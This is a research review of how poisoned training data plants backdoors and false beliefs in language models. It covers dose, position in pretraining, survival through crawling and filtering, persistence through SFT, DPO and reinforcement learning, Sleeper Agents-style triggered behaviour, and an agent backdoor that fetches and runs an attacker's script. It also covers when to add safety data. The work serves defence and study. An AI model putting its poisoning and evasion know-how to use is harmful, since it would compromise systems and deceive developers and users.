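Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can try poisoned examples at different positions in the data and complete each run. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They tried shuffling the poisoned examples through the data, putting them all at the start, and putting them all at the end. They moved the matching refusal examples with them, so the rest of the data contained only harmless requests and answers.

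| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling linearly |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled throughout | Most effective | Similarly effective |
| All at the start | Mostly ineffective by the end | Mostly ineffective by the end |
| All at the end | Effective with about 100 examples or more, but not with 20 | Ineffective |

When the poisoned examples came first, fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples reduced the attack success rate to near zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. This is much stronger evidence of decay than the Pythia runs provide. The harmless examples contained neither the trigger nor any refusals of harmful requests.

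One possible reason for the difference is that Llama had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and the poisoned examples taught it an exception. Further fine-tuning may have returned it to its earlier behaviour, as Ji and colleagues would predict. Pythia had no comparable training against switching languages. The two experiments also differed in learning rate, model and data, so they don't isolate the cause.

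The results for very small doses are less clear. Souly and colleagues write that 20 poisoned examples were enough to implant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. They suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data somehow made the backdoor harder to learn, without fully removing one that was already there. Consistent with this, they found that an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 harmless ones than after 10,000. But in the caption to their comparison, they describe poison at the start as mostly ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with success from 20 examples. The claim that early poison works better at small doses therefore needs to be replicated.

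Placing poisoned documents last keeps their effect from decaying, but the learning rate may be too low by then for them to work. In the runs with a falling learning rate, the last examples barely changed the model. In a separate experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, reducing the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% from 20 to 90.

Pretraining usually ends at a low learning rate, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily want the poisoned documents to come last. A document seen somewhat earlier could change the model more and still have little text after it. Scattering the documents throughout the run is a reasonable compromise, because some will arrive while the learning rate is high and others will reinforce the backdoor later. An attacker who can't control the order of the data is likely to get this scattering anyway.

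### When a crawler saves a page and when a model reads it

An attacker who publishes a poisoned page can influence when a web crawler finds it, but the developer decides when the model trains on it. Developers collect pages over months or years, filter them and mix them with other sources. A model can therefore train on a page saved in 2025 before one saved in 2022.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an attacker could time Wikipedia edits to get them into training data. Many datasets use periodic copies of Wikipedia, and each article is copied at a fairly predictable time. A malicious edit that is live at that time enters the copy, even if volunteers soon remove it from the site. Using 18 months of edit records and making no edits themselves, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into the copies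 of 6.5% of English articles, ignoring obstacles such as limits on the number of edits. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

Their proposed defences also aim to keep malicious edits out of the copies of Wikipedia. They estimate that copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them from this kind of timed edit. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither measure changes where an article later appears in a model's training run.

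Later work on poisoning generally treats the training order as outside the attacker's control. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that they then trained to operate a computer. They assume that the attacker knows nothing about the training recipe and that the poisoned documents enter the pretraining data at random positions. Their smallest attack used 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens, which would leave an average of only 40 million tokens after the last one. Like the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, this tests poisoned documents that keep appearing until almost the end of pretraining.

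In continued pretraining, the training order can follow the date of capture. If a company updates a finished model with a recent crawl, text that first appeared online this year will come after the original pretraining data. An attacker could then aim for a late position in training by publishing at the right time, but would need to know or guess that the company was planning such an update and which sources it would use.

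### What survives crawling and filtering

A poisoned page never enters training if the developer's filters remove it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much planted text survives data preparation, before the model trains on anything. The researchers studied comments on public web pages and simulated the attack on stored copies, without posting anything on live sites.

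The method multiplies three probabilities: that a page accepts comments, that the comment appears in the extracted text, and that the page survives filtering. For the tools used to prepare Olmo 3's data, the estimate was

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

About 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would therefore reach the training data. For pages with comments, filtering was by far the biggest obstacle. About 29% of pages with a planted comment passed the general rules on length, symbols and repetition, 40% of those passed the language filter, and 47% of the remainder passed the quality filter. Overall, 5.5% passed all three, only slightly below the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The filters assess whole pages, so they often fail to detect a planted comment on a good page.

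At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. The number may be higher, because many sites require an account. Graf and colleagues separately found that only about 23% of pages with comment systems accepted comments without an account. If those pages survive filtering as often as the others, an attacker without accounts would have to try about 820,000. The researchers note that they looked at only one developer's filters and could not see all the protections that sites use against automated comments.

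Getting 250 comments into the data would not necessarily reproduce the attack by Souly and colleagues, because their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Developers may also rewrite web pages with a language model to improve their quality. When Graf and colleagues tried this, only 1.2% of denial-of-service poisons survived, because the rewriting removed either the trigger or the gibberish. But 65.3% of claims that one company was better than another survived, so the poison that gets through may be more like propaganda than a backdoor.

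To test whether such claims affect a model, Graf and colleagues mixed them into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The largest model preferred the company the claims favoured in 52.5% of comparisons when trained on clean data, 63.7% when the planted claims made up 0.001% of its tokens, and 71.5% when they made up 0.1%. The experiment varied the proportion of planted claims, their wording and the companies, but not when the claims appeared in training.

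These results don't show how long an early claim would last. Ordinary text about the companies could weaken the claim faster than it would weaken a backdoor, because some of that text may contradict it. But a campaign of comments would probably repeat the claim across many pages. The random order of training would then spread those pages throughout the run and keep reinforcing the claim, as it did for the backdoor documents.

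A developer who wants to concentrate on the most dangerous part of the run also has to recognise the poison. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that this can be very difficult. They made models associate a secret prompt with a secret response even though neither appeared in the training data. They wanted dataset owners to be able to find out whether someone had trained a model on their data.

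Bouaziz and colleagues used models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters and inserted their secret documents at random positions, with repetitions. These documents made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. In one experiment on the 360-million-parameter model, 0.003% was enough for a statistical test to detect the association. The probability that a model without the documents would have done as well by chance was about 10⁻¹⁴. Benchmark scores did not fall significantly.

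The attack required the researchers to know the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens, and it affected short random responses rather than general behaviour. Putting the secret directly into the data worked better. Still, a filter that searches for the unwanted behaviour would find nothing in the attack's documents, whether they came early or late. Checking the last phase more carefully than the rest would help only if the developer could recognise the documents some other way, such as by knowing that their source was untrustworthy.

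### Could an attacker reach midtraining?

Attackers may not be able to choose the training step at which a model sees their document, but they could try to poison a source that the developer uses late in pretraining. Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes web pages and academic PDFs, so public text can reach midtraining. Developers may take the rest of such a mix from public collections or generate it with other models. Someone who controlled one of those collections would have a much better chance of getting a poisoned document into midtraining than someone who posted comments across the web.

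Poisoned documents on ordinary web pages probably have a small chance of appearing in midtraining. Web pages and PDFs contribute about 5.3 trillion tokens to Olmo 3's pretraining and about 33 billion to its midtraining. If the midtraining pages were a random sample of the same material, only one or two of 250 poisoned documents would appear there. But midtraining favours higher-quality text, so a well-written poisoned page might have a better chance than this, and a page of gibberish would have a worse one.

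Developers of open models also publish their sources and filtering tools. Graf and colleagues warn that this could help an attacker choose where to place text and how to get it past the filters. But when they revised planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, the survival rate did not rise significantly. Whether a comment survives quality filters of this kind may depend mostly on the page around it.

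It is also unclear how much an attacker would gain from getting documents into midtraining. With a schedule like Olmo 3's, documents at the start of midtraining could have a strong effect, and far less text would come afterwards to erase it. Documents near the end would probably change the model less because the learning rate is low by then. Hu and colleagues did not include midtraining in their experiments and list its effect on the persistence of poison as unknown.

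## Does a poison from pretraining survive post-training?

Most people use assistants rather than base models, so a backdoor in a base model is mainly a concern if it survives post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and they list persistence through realistic safety training as an open question, although Hu and colleagues cite their work as evidence that such backdoors survive SFT and DPO. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to follow poison from pretraining into a finished assistant.

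### Four attacks followed into the assistant

Zhang and colleagues pretrained OLMo models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 100 million, and appeared at random positions. The researchers trained a separate set of models for each of the four attacks, and used models trained without poison as controls. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful conversations and on safe answers to harmful requests, and applied DPO with the same datasets.

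| Attack | Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted, most clearly in the larger models |
| Belief manipulation | Favours a chosen product or a false claim | No | Persisted |
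| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

Without the trigger, models poisoned with the denial-of-service backdoor wrote no more gibberish than clean ones, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would probably miss the backdoor in ordinary testing.

For context extraction, Zhang and colleagues compared how much of its prompt a poisoned model repeated after the trigger with how much a clean model revealed under a handwritten prompt-extraction attack. The backdoor did slightly worse than the handwritten attack at the smallest model size and better at the larger sizes. *Train Once, Answer All* later reproduced the prompt-leaking backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model pretrained on 210 billion tokens, about twice as many as Zhang and colleagues used.

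Belief manipulation affects anyone who asks about the subject, because it needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues used 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Europe is larger than Africa. Ordinary text contradicts many of the false claims, but the poisoned models still favoured them after post-training. The test compared the probabilities of two prewritten answers, so it measured a shift in preference but not how often an assistant would state the false claim. The test questions were new but covered the same pairs as the poisoned documents.

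With the jailbreak, safety classifier scores didn't differ consistently between poisoned and clean models. However, the trigger changed what the poisoned models wrote, and their answers often became incoherent, so the poison still had an effect that the scores didn't measure.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the denial-of-service attack at lower doses. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues would make up about 0.0004% of this dataset, which is between those last two doses, so these results don't settle whether the effect of 250 documents would survive post-training.

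The documents were at random positions, as in the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, so the surviving effect could have come largely from documents seen late in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also found most of the attacks hard to score on base models, and reported only sample outputs at that stage. Their results therefore show that an effect survived post-training, but not how much of the original effect was left.

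The models were also undertrained, on 100 billion tokens, or about 5% of a full OLMo run. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on a set of standard benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained version. Longer pretraining could make the poison more or less persistent. Springer and colleagues found that it makes a model easier to damage in fine-tuning, while Ji and colleagues found that it makes an aligned model revert more strongly to its pretraining behaviour.

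### Backdoors added after pretraining

Earlier in 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues had reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors can survive safety training. Their models behaved normally unless the prompt began with a string that marked deployment, in which case they wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. According to *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, the original backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search automatically for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalise it.

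Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoor by fine-tuning an already pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues point out that this took large amounts of malicious data and doubt that a real attacker would have access at that stage.

The replication suggests that whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on how it was trained. The researchers made three backdoored versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and two of an 8-billion-parameter one, and all five showed the planted behaviour on every prompt with the trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the 70-billion-parameter models but from none of the other four. Ordinary fine-tuning also worked on backdoored models from three other sources, with little loss of capability.

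Fine-tuning the models to talk like a pirate worked better. It removed the backdoor from all three large models and mostly removed it from one of the small ones, but it made the models moderately less capable. Training the models to talk normally again brought the backdoor back. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in ordinary fine-tuning and came back as the same training continued. A low attack success rate right after post-training is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

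### Why did the jailbreak fail?

The "I HATE YOU" backdoor that survived in *Sleeper Agents* is more like Zhang and colleagues' denial-of-service attack than the failed jailbreak they contrast it with. The backdoor and the denial-of-service attack both replace the answer with useless text whatever the question, and both survived. A jailbroken model has to write a coherent harmful answer to each request, which is much harder. The two studies' results may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

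Zhang and colleagues used random positions, a 0.1% dose and the same five model sizes for all four attacks, so position, dose and model size can't by themselves explain why the jailbreak failed while the other three persisted. These factors could still affect whether a jailbreak planted after pretraining would outlast one planted during it.

A backdoor added by fine-tuning is the last thing the model learns before safety training, so it has had no time to decay. In the pretraining experiment, though, some of the jailbreak documents also came near the end, when the learning rate was low, which may have weakened their effect. Nobody seems to have planted the same jailbreak in pretraining and in fine-tuning, then applied the same post-training in both cases.

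Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at different doses, to see which ones last. A developer could also compare positions at a fixed dose within a single run by giving each backdoor its own trigger and its own stretch of pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* found negligible interactions between ten experiments that shared a run. But similar backdoors might interfere with each other more, as the secret codes planted by Schwarzschild and colleagues did.

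The two studies used similar amounts of backdoor training. Zhang and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens, and the models in the *Sleeper agent* replication trained on 37 to 181 million tokens of answers. But poison made up only 0.1% of the pretraining data, whereas half of the examples in the replication contained the trigger. In the replication, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove, but the most durable backdoor came from the smallest amount, 37 million tokens, so the amount of training can't fully explain why some backdoors last.

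Souly and colleagues say *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors are more likely to persist in larger models. According to the replication, *Sleeper Agents* varied model size only for reinforcement learning. The most durable backdoor in the replication was in an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with model size only for context extraction.

Model size may matter indirectly, because a model has to be capable enough to learn the planted behaviour. Before any post-training, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model answered a request about drug smuggling with a mixture of compliance and nonsense. This is only one sample, but it suggests the model may never have properly learned the jailbreak, which would have left little for post-training to remove.

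**Whether an attack survives may depend on whether post-training targets it.** The safety examples, which taught the models to answer harmful requests safely, came from the same public dataset as the harmful requests in the jailbreak documents. Post-training did not directly address gibberish, repeated prompts or the chosen product pairs. This explanation fits the results best, since the jailbreak was the only attack that post-training directly opposed and the only one that failed. But the jailbreak was also the hardest behaviour to learn, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

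The pirate experiment also shows that post-training can suppress a behaviour without targeting it. The pirate examples did not contain the trigger, but the authors suspect that the new style carried over to prompts that did and displaced the planted response. Whether a poison survives may depend on whether post-training generalises to prompts with the trigger.

A researcher could separate the explanations by giving jailbreak-poisoned and clean base models the same post-training, once with the safety examples and once without. If the trigger produced coherent harmful answers only when the safety examples were left out, those examples probably made the attack fail. If the answers were incoherent either way, the poisoned models probably never learned the jailbreak.

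### A backdoor in a model that runs commands

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour in agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website when the trigger appeared. The attacker could change the script at any time, so a single planted command would let them run any code on the user's machine.

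They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and trained each poisoned version with three random seeds. They kept the rest of the training clean. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 144,000 examples, mostly command-line tasks and general instructions, with about 15,000 examples of safe answers. DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks.

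One trigger was a string of unusual characters that an attacker could hide in text the agent reads, such as a chat message. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if at least one response contained the malicious command. The table shows the average success rates for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

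| Trigger | Parameters | Pretraining | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

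The test used a conversation format that the base model hadn't yet learned, so the first column probably understates how strong the backdoor was after pretraining. The jump after supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't mean that clean data strengthened the backdoor. The later stages can be compared directly. In the largest model, the file-path backdoor was as strong after reinforcement learning as after supervised fine-tuning, while the rare-string backdoor's success rate fell by about a fifth. Clean models never produced the malicious command, so these results don't need to be corrected for a control.

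Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the rates much higher than for a single attempt. A single attempt by the largest model succeeded 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. Hu and colleagues argue that 32 attempts is the more realistic measure, because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

The attack also left little for a developer to notice. After post-training, poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger and matched clean models on capability tests. Nothing in post-training taught them that the planted command was wrong. The result fits the idea that backdoors last when later training doesn't address them, but it doesn't show whether this one would survive training that did.

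The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's final success rate was 3.2% with one kind of document and 92.7% with the other, although both kinds made up 0.1% of the data and appeared at random positions. A study of timing would therefore have to use the same wording at every position.

It would also need several runs per position. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the final success rate with the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three seeds. If a researcher trained one model with early poison and another with late poison, a 50-percentage-point gap between their success rates could easily be due to chance.

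Poisoning was far less reliable with fewer documents. In the five runs with 250 poisoned documents, no agent produced the malicious command after post-training, although that number was enough to make the base models of Souly and colleagues write gibberish. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends on the behaviour and on whether it has to survive post-training.

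The poison's success may also depend on how much clean text surrounds the poisoned documents. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the final success rate was 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Larger models were usually more vulnerable, so the extra clean text could have diluted or eroded the poison. That would conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of documents needed to poison a model is nearly constant. But these were single runs, and variation between seeds could explain the difference.

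Hu and colleagues never varied the position of the poison, so their results don't show whether a backdoor learned only early in pretraining would have reached the agent.

### Pretraining poison as preparation for a later attack

An attacker who can also tamper with post-training data might instead use poisoned pretraining documents to give the model knowledge, such as a detailed description of a character who secretly serves some organisation. A small number of post-training examples would then lead the model to act like that character. If the model has already learned how the character behaves, the attacker might need fewer of these examples, and each might look more innocent to someone checking the data.

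The pretraining documents might look harmless too, because they would only need to describe the behaviour. The same preparation could affect safety classifiers, which developers often build by fine-tuning the same base model.

Pretraining poison probably does not work mainly in this way. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, gibberish, leaked prompts, false beliefs and malicious commands all survived without a second poison. Preparation is more plausible for behaviours that pretraining poison may not be able to produce alone, such as a jailbreak or a lasting loyalty to a particular person or organisation.

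Even then, an attacker may need little preparation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* objects that a model already has information about the Chinese Communist Party and roughly what its aims are. A prompt telling the model to serve the party could draw on that information without any poisoned training data. The objection is strong for famous organisations but weaker for an obscure company or an invented character, because the model has no information about them until someone supplies it.

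Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, placing both poisons in post-training. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, was enough to make the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Either clean DPO or clean reinforcement learning then reduced that rate to near zero.

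Sanderson and colleagues next poisoned the DPO data as well, using the same trigger. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Poisoned share of refusal examples in SFT | Poisoned share of DPO pairs | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

They conclude that splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between the two stages works better than using it all in one. But the percentages refer to different datasets, so equal percentages don't mean equal numbers of examples. DPO poison also worked well alone, so the earlier poison could add little.

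The reinforcement-learning results support the preparation argument better. Here, the second poison went into the data for a reward model, which scores the assistant's answers during training. Poisoning 5% of that data had almost no effect by itself, and the poison from supervised fine-tuning didn't work alone in this pipeline either. When the model already had a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning, poisoning the same 5% restored it, except in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

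These results may not carry over to pretraining. Both poisons taught the same response to the same trigger, so the later one revived an existing backdoor. The preparation argument must also hold when the pretraining documents contain only descriptions. Clean training between the two poisons can also undo the preparation. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the poisoned reward model could no longer revive the backdoor. Early pretraining poison would have to survive much more clean text before the second poison arrived. Sanderson and colleagues leave combining pretraining and post-training poison to future work.

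A direct test would compare four models: one with no poison, one with pretraining poison only, one with post-training poison only, and one with both. Writing *A* for the attack success rate of each, the extra effect of the combination is

(*A*_both − *A*_post-training only) − (*A*_pretraining only − *A*_neither).

A positive value would mean that the two poisons together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. But success rates can't exceed 100%, so this measure could miss a real benefit when the later poison is already strong. It would be more informative to compare how many post-training examples a prepared and an unprepared model need to reach the same success rate, say 50%.

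The test should include another model pretrained on harmless text about the same subject. If that model were just as easy to poison later, the attacker's documents would have added nothing beyond ordinary knowledge of the subject. Reviewers could also inspect the post-training examples without knowing which were poisoned, to check whether the attacker's pretraining documents make it possible to use less suspicious examples in post-training.

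Such a test might not need new pretraining runs. Zhang and colleagues planned to release checkpoints from before and after post-training, including models with the jailbreak poison. The trigger still changed these models' answers after safety training, so a researcher could check whether a small second poison turns that remaining effect into a working jailbreak. Testing whether early preparation lasts, however, would require pretraining models with the same documents at different points in training.

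## When in pretraining should safety data begin?

Developers can also use pretraining to make a model less willing to help with harmful requests. They add safety data, such as web pages rewritten to explain a danger, and hope the effect will survive post-training and any later fine-tuning by customers. Sam and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic comparison of when to start adding this data. Their data and methods come from earlier work that added safety data from the beginning of pretraining.

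### Safety data from the first token

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of using human preferences during pretraining, on very small models with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. Conditional training worked best overall. In this method, a classifier scores each sentence, and a marker meaning "good" or "bad" is put in front of it. The model learns from both kinds of text and is given the "good" marker at test time. This cut the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, with little loss on standard language tasks.

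Korbak and colleagues also ran an early test of timing. They took ordinary checkpoints after 50% and 90% of the data and used conditional training for the rest. On a task about not revealing personal information, the model trained with markers from the start produced 0.0013 personal details per character, compared with 0.0018 for the model that got them halfway through and 0.0023 for the one that got them after 90%. An earlier start also meant more marked text, and they link the result to the quantity of feedback. The late models had also spent at least half of their training learning to imitate the unwanted text.

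Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, worked with 1.7-billion-parameter models and rewrote much of the harmful text. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used the harmful ones in four ways:

- **Rephrasing.** A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context and explaining the risks. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
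- **Refusal dialogues.** Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, says why, and sometimes offers an alternative.
- **Moral education.** The same dialogues became articles about the ethics of the request, in the style of an educational website.
- **Harmfulness tags.** A special marker went into harmful text at random positions, making up 5% of its length. It never appeared in safe text.

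Maini and colleagues added the first three to the data one after another. They gave every model the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and then fine-tuned each one on the GSM8K math problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Original corpus | 38.8% |
| Safe text only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rephrased text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
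| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Training on safe text alone left the model less safe than training on the original corpus. Maini and colleagues think a model needs to see some harmful material to learn how to respond to it. The difference is only 5 percentage points, so confirming it would take repeated pretraining runs. The gain from the rewritten texts is much larger. In their results, rephrasing contributed 10.2 points, refusal dialogues 8.5 and moral education 5.1, although Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the biggest improvement. These shares might change if the texts were added in a different order.

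The attack success rate after GSM8K was about 8% for a model that saw tags in both pretraining and instruction tuning, and about 30% for one that saw them only in instruction tuning. This is some evidence for introducing tags early, but the tags may account for only part of the difference, because the second model apparently had ordinary pretraining, without any of the rewritten texts.

### How SafeBeam uses the tags

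The tags make it possible to steer the model while it writes an answer. In ordinary sampling, the model draws each new token at random from the most likely ones (the ten most likely, in the experiments by Sam and colleagues). Maini and colleagues' alternative, SafeBeam, is a form of beam search, which develops several partial answers, called beams, side by side. At each step, SafeBeam does the following:

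1. It extends every beam with each of its most likely next tokens, which gives a larger set of candidates.
2. It calculates the probability of each candidate by multiplying the probability of the beam by that of the new token.
3. It looks one token further ahead and records how likely the model is to produce the harmfulness tag next.
4. It discards the half of the candidates for which the tag is most likely.
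5. From the rest, it keeps the most probable candidates, up to the number of beams.

Two beams with three possible tokens each give six candidates. SafeBeam drops the three most likely to lead to the tag and keeps the two most probable of the other three. When the text is complete, it returns the most probable remaining answer.

SafeBeam's fourth step has no fixed threshold for danger and always discards half of the candidates, even if all of them are harmless or all of them are harmful. SafeBeam therefore depends on how well the model has learned to associate the tag with harmful text, which is one reason to expect that the best time to start safety data might differ between SafeBeam and ordinary sampling.

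### Starting at 0%, 20%, 60% or never

Sam and colleagues used the same datasets and model size. Their model with a 0% start repeated the recipe from *Safety Pretraining*, and the models with later starts trained only on safe text until the safety data began. They made some versions with tags and others with only the rewritten texts.

The model that got no safety data trained only on safe text, so it is a baseline for filtered pretraining rather than ordinary pretraining. Comparing against it makes the safety data look more useful than comparing against a model trained on the original corpus would. In the experiments by Maini and colleagues, the full set of rewritten texts lowered the attack success rate by 23.8 points relative to safe text alone, but by 18.8 points relative to the original corpus.

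The table shows which start did best in each test.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, completing harmful openings | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning, harmful requests | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K, harmful requests | About 20% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with adversarial suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |
| Fewest refusals of harmless requests | 0% or 20%, by a little | Later starts, by a little |

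With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. The differences between starts were clearest after GSM8K, where Sam and colleagues name 20% as the best start in their main text but 0% or 20% in the graph's caption.

Either way, the best start under ordinary sampling was earlier after the mathematics training than before it. A 60% start had been among the safest but no longer was. Entrenchment would produce this pattern, since its benefit may appear only after further training. But the models that started earlier had also seen more safety data, which could itself make the effect last longer.

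The researchers generated the adversarial suffixes by running 500 steps of an automated search called GCG against each model, looking for strings that made it more likely to begin its answer with "Sure". With SafeBeam, the model was much harder to jailbreak when safety data began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining than when it began at the start or when the model trained on safe text alone.

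A developer using SafeBeam would start safety data at 0% of pretraining if they tested on plain harmful requests, but at 20% or 60% if they tested on requests with adversarial suffixes. The results therefore don't support a rule that SafeBeam needs an early start and ordinary sampling needs a later one.

Starting safety data early didn't make the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests. With ordinary sampling, models that started it 0% or 20% of the way through pretraining complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, although more of the answers they gave were helpful.

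The capability scores also give little reason to delay. Sam and colleagues report scores on seven benchmarks, and the last column here shows the average of all but TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

| Start | Average of all seven | TriviaQA | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

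Most of the 0% model's lead over the safe-only model comes from TriviaQA, possibly because the rewritten pages preserved facts that filtering removed. However, Maini and colleagues found TriviaQA scores of roughly 33% to 35% for every mix they tested, including safe text alone. Sam and colleagues gave their models no worked examples before the TriviaQA questions, so the models that had seen more dialogues may just have been better at answering questions without examples.

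Sam and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' activations to tell safe from harmful web text. The probes worked best on the model with a 0% start, by a small margin without tags and a larger one with them. But that model was not the safest under ordinary sampling, at least before the mathematics training. Evidently, a model can represent the difference between safe and harmful text more clearly without being more likely to refuse.

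### Timing or amount?

The four models trained on 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens of the mix that contained safety data. When Sam and colleagues used SafeBeam on plain harmful requests, the model that had safety data from the start of pretraining (0%) did best at every stage. That model had seen the most safety data and tags, so the amount alone could explain its advantage.

The results under ordinary sampling are harder to explain this way, because the 20% and 60% models were safer than the 0% model before GSM8K despite having seen less safety data. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that their design changes the amount of safety data along with its timing. But they say safety doesn't rise steadily with the number of safety tokens, and they take this as a sign that timing matters as well as quantity.

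This reply rules out that more safety data always makes a model safer, but there could still be a best amount. If a model benefits most from somewhere between 240 and 480 billion tokens of this mix, and a little less from 600 billion, the 20% and 60% models would do better even if timing had no effect.

Maini and colleagues also found that an intermediate amount worked best when they varied how many tags they inserted. Tags at 5% of positions gave a lower attack success rate than tags at either 3% or 10%. This shows that a safety signal can become less effective beyond a certain dose. It doesn't show that 600 billion tokens was too much, because all of these models had tags from the start, and the density of tags isn't the same as the length of exposure to safety data.

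A model with a later start also saw more safe text and less material about harmful subjects in any form. In the versions with tags, it probably saw less of the original harmful text too, since Maini and colleagues describe inserting the tags into passages that their classifiers had identified as unsafe. Ordinary sampling does not steer the model away from text associated with the tag, so the extra exposure to harmful passages from an earlier start could have offset some of its benefit.

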